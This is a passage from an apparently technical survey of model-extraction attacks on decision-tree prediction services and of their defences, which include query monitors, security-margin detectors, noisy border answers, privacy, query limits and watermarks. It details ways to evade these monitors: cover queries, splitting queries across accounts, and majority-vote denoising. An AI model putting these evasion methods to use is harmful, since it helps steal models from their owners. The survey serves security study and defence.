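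In one test, ten users ran path-finding at the same time. After 1,000 queries each, the coverage status was 28% for one user, 51% for three and 69% for five.

A greedy search can miss accounts that look harmless on their own. Suppose one account runs the boundary search along x from (50, 50) and another runs it along y. Their combined queries recover all of leaf D, but each account's queries lie on a single line, so both accounts have a status of zero and the greedy search has no basis for starting with either.

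Pooling all queries would catch every group of colluding attackers, but honest customers' combined queries also cover the tree. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) argue in *BDPL* that a monitor that pools queries to guard against collusion will raise many false alarms and eventually shut the service down.

### Recognising a line search

Plain bisection is easy to spot because its inputs differ in one feature and the gaps between them halve. An attacker can hide this pattern by alternating between searches. Splitting each interval at a random point instead of the middle also helps hide it, but takes about 39% more queries per threshold on average.

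An attacker will find it harder to hide how close the queries are to the thresholds. Bisecting a range of 100 to a precision of 0.001 uses 17 midpoints per threshold, and the last ten are all within 1 of the threshold. The attacker can avoid this only by accepting a less precise copy.

Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, base a detector on this closeness. They place a strip called a security margin along the borders of each leaf region and set its width from the training data. For each leaf, the detector calculates the share of queries that fall in the margin. It raises an alarm if the average share over all leaves exceeds 0.3. With ordinary test records as queries, the average never exceeded 0.2 on any of the five data sets.

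The next table shows the share of leaves that path-finding recovered before the service blocked it. In the last two columns, the attacker also sent harmless cover queries to lower the average. The random version used 40 cover queries per attack query, and the other used five, drawn from a known half of the training data.

| Data set | Average leaves | Queries without the defence | No cover | Random cover | Known records as cover |
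|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 9% | 100% | 94% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 20% | 46% | 89% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 10% | 8% | 32% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 20% | 48% | 99% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 11% | 11% | 100% |

Random cover queries often fail because they miss small leaves, so attack queries make up most of the count there. Realistic records reach more leaves. An attacker with half of the training data who sent 40 cover queries per attack query recovered every tree completely.

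Sending five cover queries with each attack query raises the number of queries needed to copy the Wine Quality tree from 9,615 to about 57,700. An attacker who also needs real predictions may not mind, because queries they would have paid for anyway can serve as cover.

Sending queries more slowly does not change the share that falls in the margin, so it helps an attacker only if the detector discards old queries. An attacker can also split the queries among several accounts. If the detector pools all customers, honest queries lower the overall share in the margin and help hide the attack. If it counts each account separately, every attacking account still has a high share, but an account with only a few queries gives the detector little evidence.

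Quiring and colleagues also tried returning random answers after an alarm instead of blocking the account. Neighbouring replies then rarely match, so the line search keeps dividing intervals that contain no threshold. The researchers stopped these attacks after a million queries. After a false alarm, random answers would be worse for an honest customer than a blocked account, because the customer might act on them.

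False alarms may be more common than the five tests suggest. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) cites earlier work that found a high false-alarm rate for this type of defence and considered it unsuitable for inputs with many features.

### Random answers near the borders

Zheng and colleagues give random answers only where they hurt an attacker most. Their defence, for services that return labels alone, marks a zone of width Δ on each side of the border between two labels. To decide whether an input lies in the zone, the service raises and lowers each feature by Δ and checks whether the label changes. Outside the zone it returns the true label. Inside, it keeps the true label with probability

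1/2 + √(e²ᵇ − 1) / (2 + 2eᵇ)

and otherwise returns the other one. The number b is the privacy budget, and a smaller b means more noise. With b = 0.01, the setting in the main experiments, the service flips about 46% of the labels in the zone.

The guarantee is that an attacker who sees the replies to any two inputs in the zone can hardly tell whether their true labels match. For b = 0.01, the odds of a match stay between 0.99 and 1.01 to 1.

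Suppose the example tree uses this defence with Δ = 5, and leaves A and E predict "approve" while the others predict "reject". Replies to a line search at y = 50 are then unreliable for x from 36 to 45, so the search can return a threshold almost anywhere in that range, or several false ones.

Sending the same input again does not help the attacker, because the service stores its first answer and repeats it. But the service draws new noise for every different input, and with a tree the attacker can easily find different inputs that have the same true label, here by keeping x at 41 and varying y by small decimals. With about 540 such replies, the majority label is the true one with 95% reliability.

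Another method needs even fewer queries. Outside the zone, all replies at a given x agree as long as y stays in the same leaf and away from other borders. Inside the zone, 20 replies would all agree only about four times in a million. The attacker can therefore find where the noise begins and ends, at 36 and 45, and place the threshold in the middle. This attack follows from the definition of the zone, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it. Their later version lets the noise fade gradually with distance, which removes the sharp edges.

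Zheng, Ye and colleagues, in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, tested the defence on eight combinations of a data set with a logistic regression or neural network. For inputs in the zone, it lowered the copies' agreement with their targets by up to 12 percentage points. In seven of the eight combinations, more than 80% of the replies to test records stayed correct. The 2020 paper on query flooding points out that copies could still reach nearly 90% agreement when the attacker sent many queries.

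The loss of accuracy could be severe for a tree with many leaves, since its borders can be close to most inputs. Even in the small example with Δ = 5, the zone contains 20.6% of all inputs, and the service would give the wrong label for almost 10% of all inputs. The errors fall on borderline cases, such as applicants who only just qualify for a loan. Because the service stores its answers, an applicant who applies again with the same details gets the same wrong decision.

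### Why private training data does not protect the tree

Differential privacy usually protects the training records. It requires that adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any resulting model, so an attacker who sees the model learns little about an individual. The guarantee does not limit how much the attacker can learn about the model itself.

Tramèr and colleagues show that a training method can keep its data private without preventing extraction of the model. Their example ignores its data and sets every weight to zero, so it is perfectly private, but an attacker can easily recover the weights. Likewise, if an owner wrote a tree by hand from a published rulebook, it would reveal nothing about any customer's records, but path-finding would copy it as easily as any other tree.

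Tramèr and colleagues suggest applying differential privacy to the model's parameters instead, so that an attacker could not use the replies to tell similar models apart. They leave open how this would work.

*AUTOLYCUS* (2023), the preprint that presents the attack of that name, tests three differentially private methods. One did not significantly affect the decision boundaries and did not stop extraction. Strong noise on the explanations could prevent extraction, but it reduced their usefulness more than it weakened the attack.

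### Query limits and prices

A limit on the number of queries delays an attack without changing any reply. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, copying the tax tree from the 2016 experiments would take 102 days by path-finding, or 30 days by the top-down attack, which uses incomplete inputs. The German Credit tree would take two days. Five accounts could split the top-down attack on the tax tree and finish in six days. The limit would also block honest customers who need 5,000 predictions a day, so it suits services whose customers each make only a few queries.

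Sharing also weakens the proposal to charge customers according to their extraction status. If the price rose when an account's status reached 50%, five accounts at 28% each would all pay the lower rate, although together they had reached 69%.

### Ownership marks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's predictions that helps an owner prove where a copy came from, but it does not prevent extraction.

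Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles*, designed a watermark for random forests. The owner chooses a signature with one bit per tree and a small secret set of training records. During training, these records gain weight until every tree with bit 0 classifies them all correctly and every tree with bit 1 misclassifies them all. To test a suspected copy, a legal authority submits the secret records among ordinary ones and compares each tree's votes with the signature. Calzavara and colleagues prove that forging such a pattern for a different signature is NP-hard.

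The watermarking scheme assumes that the thief has the original forest and leaves it unchanged. A copy made from the forest's combined predictions would probably lose the watermark, and the Tree Reconstruction Attack copies only these predictions, not the separate votes. For example, with five trees and the signature 01001, three trees vote correctly on every secret record, so the majority vote is correct and looks normal.

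*Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Chung, Lao and Zhao, 2025) puts the mark in the final prediction instead. The models it covers add up the outputs of many trees, each correcting the ones before it. The owner selects some inputs and adjusts the existing trees until the model gives them chosen wrong labels. Unrelated models often make the same ordinary mistakes, so those mistakes would be poor evidence. If the model already gets a selected input wrong, the owner therefore switches it to a different wrong label.

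They report that the marks withstand later fine-tuning, which is a different threat from extraction. An exact copy would reproduce the marks, because it gives the same output as the target on every input, including the deliberate errors. An approximate copy could miss them, especially if the owner hid them among unusual inputs, as in one of the four methods.

The owner also needs to be able to query the copy. This is possible when a competitor resells its predictions, but not when a customer runs it privately to avoid fees.
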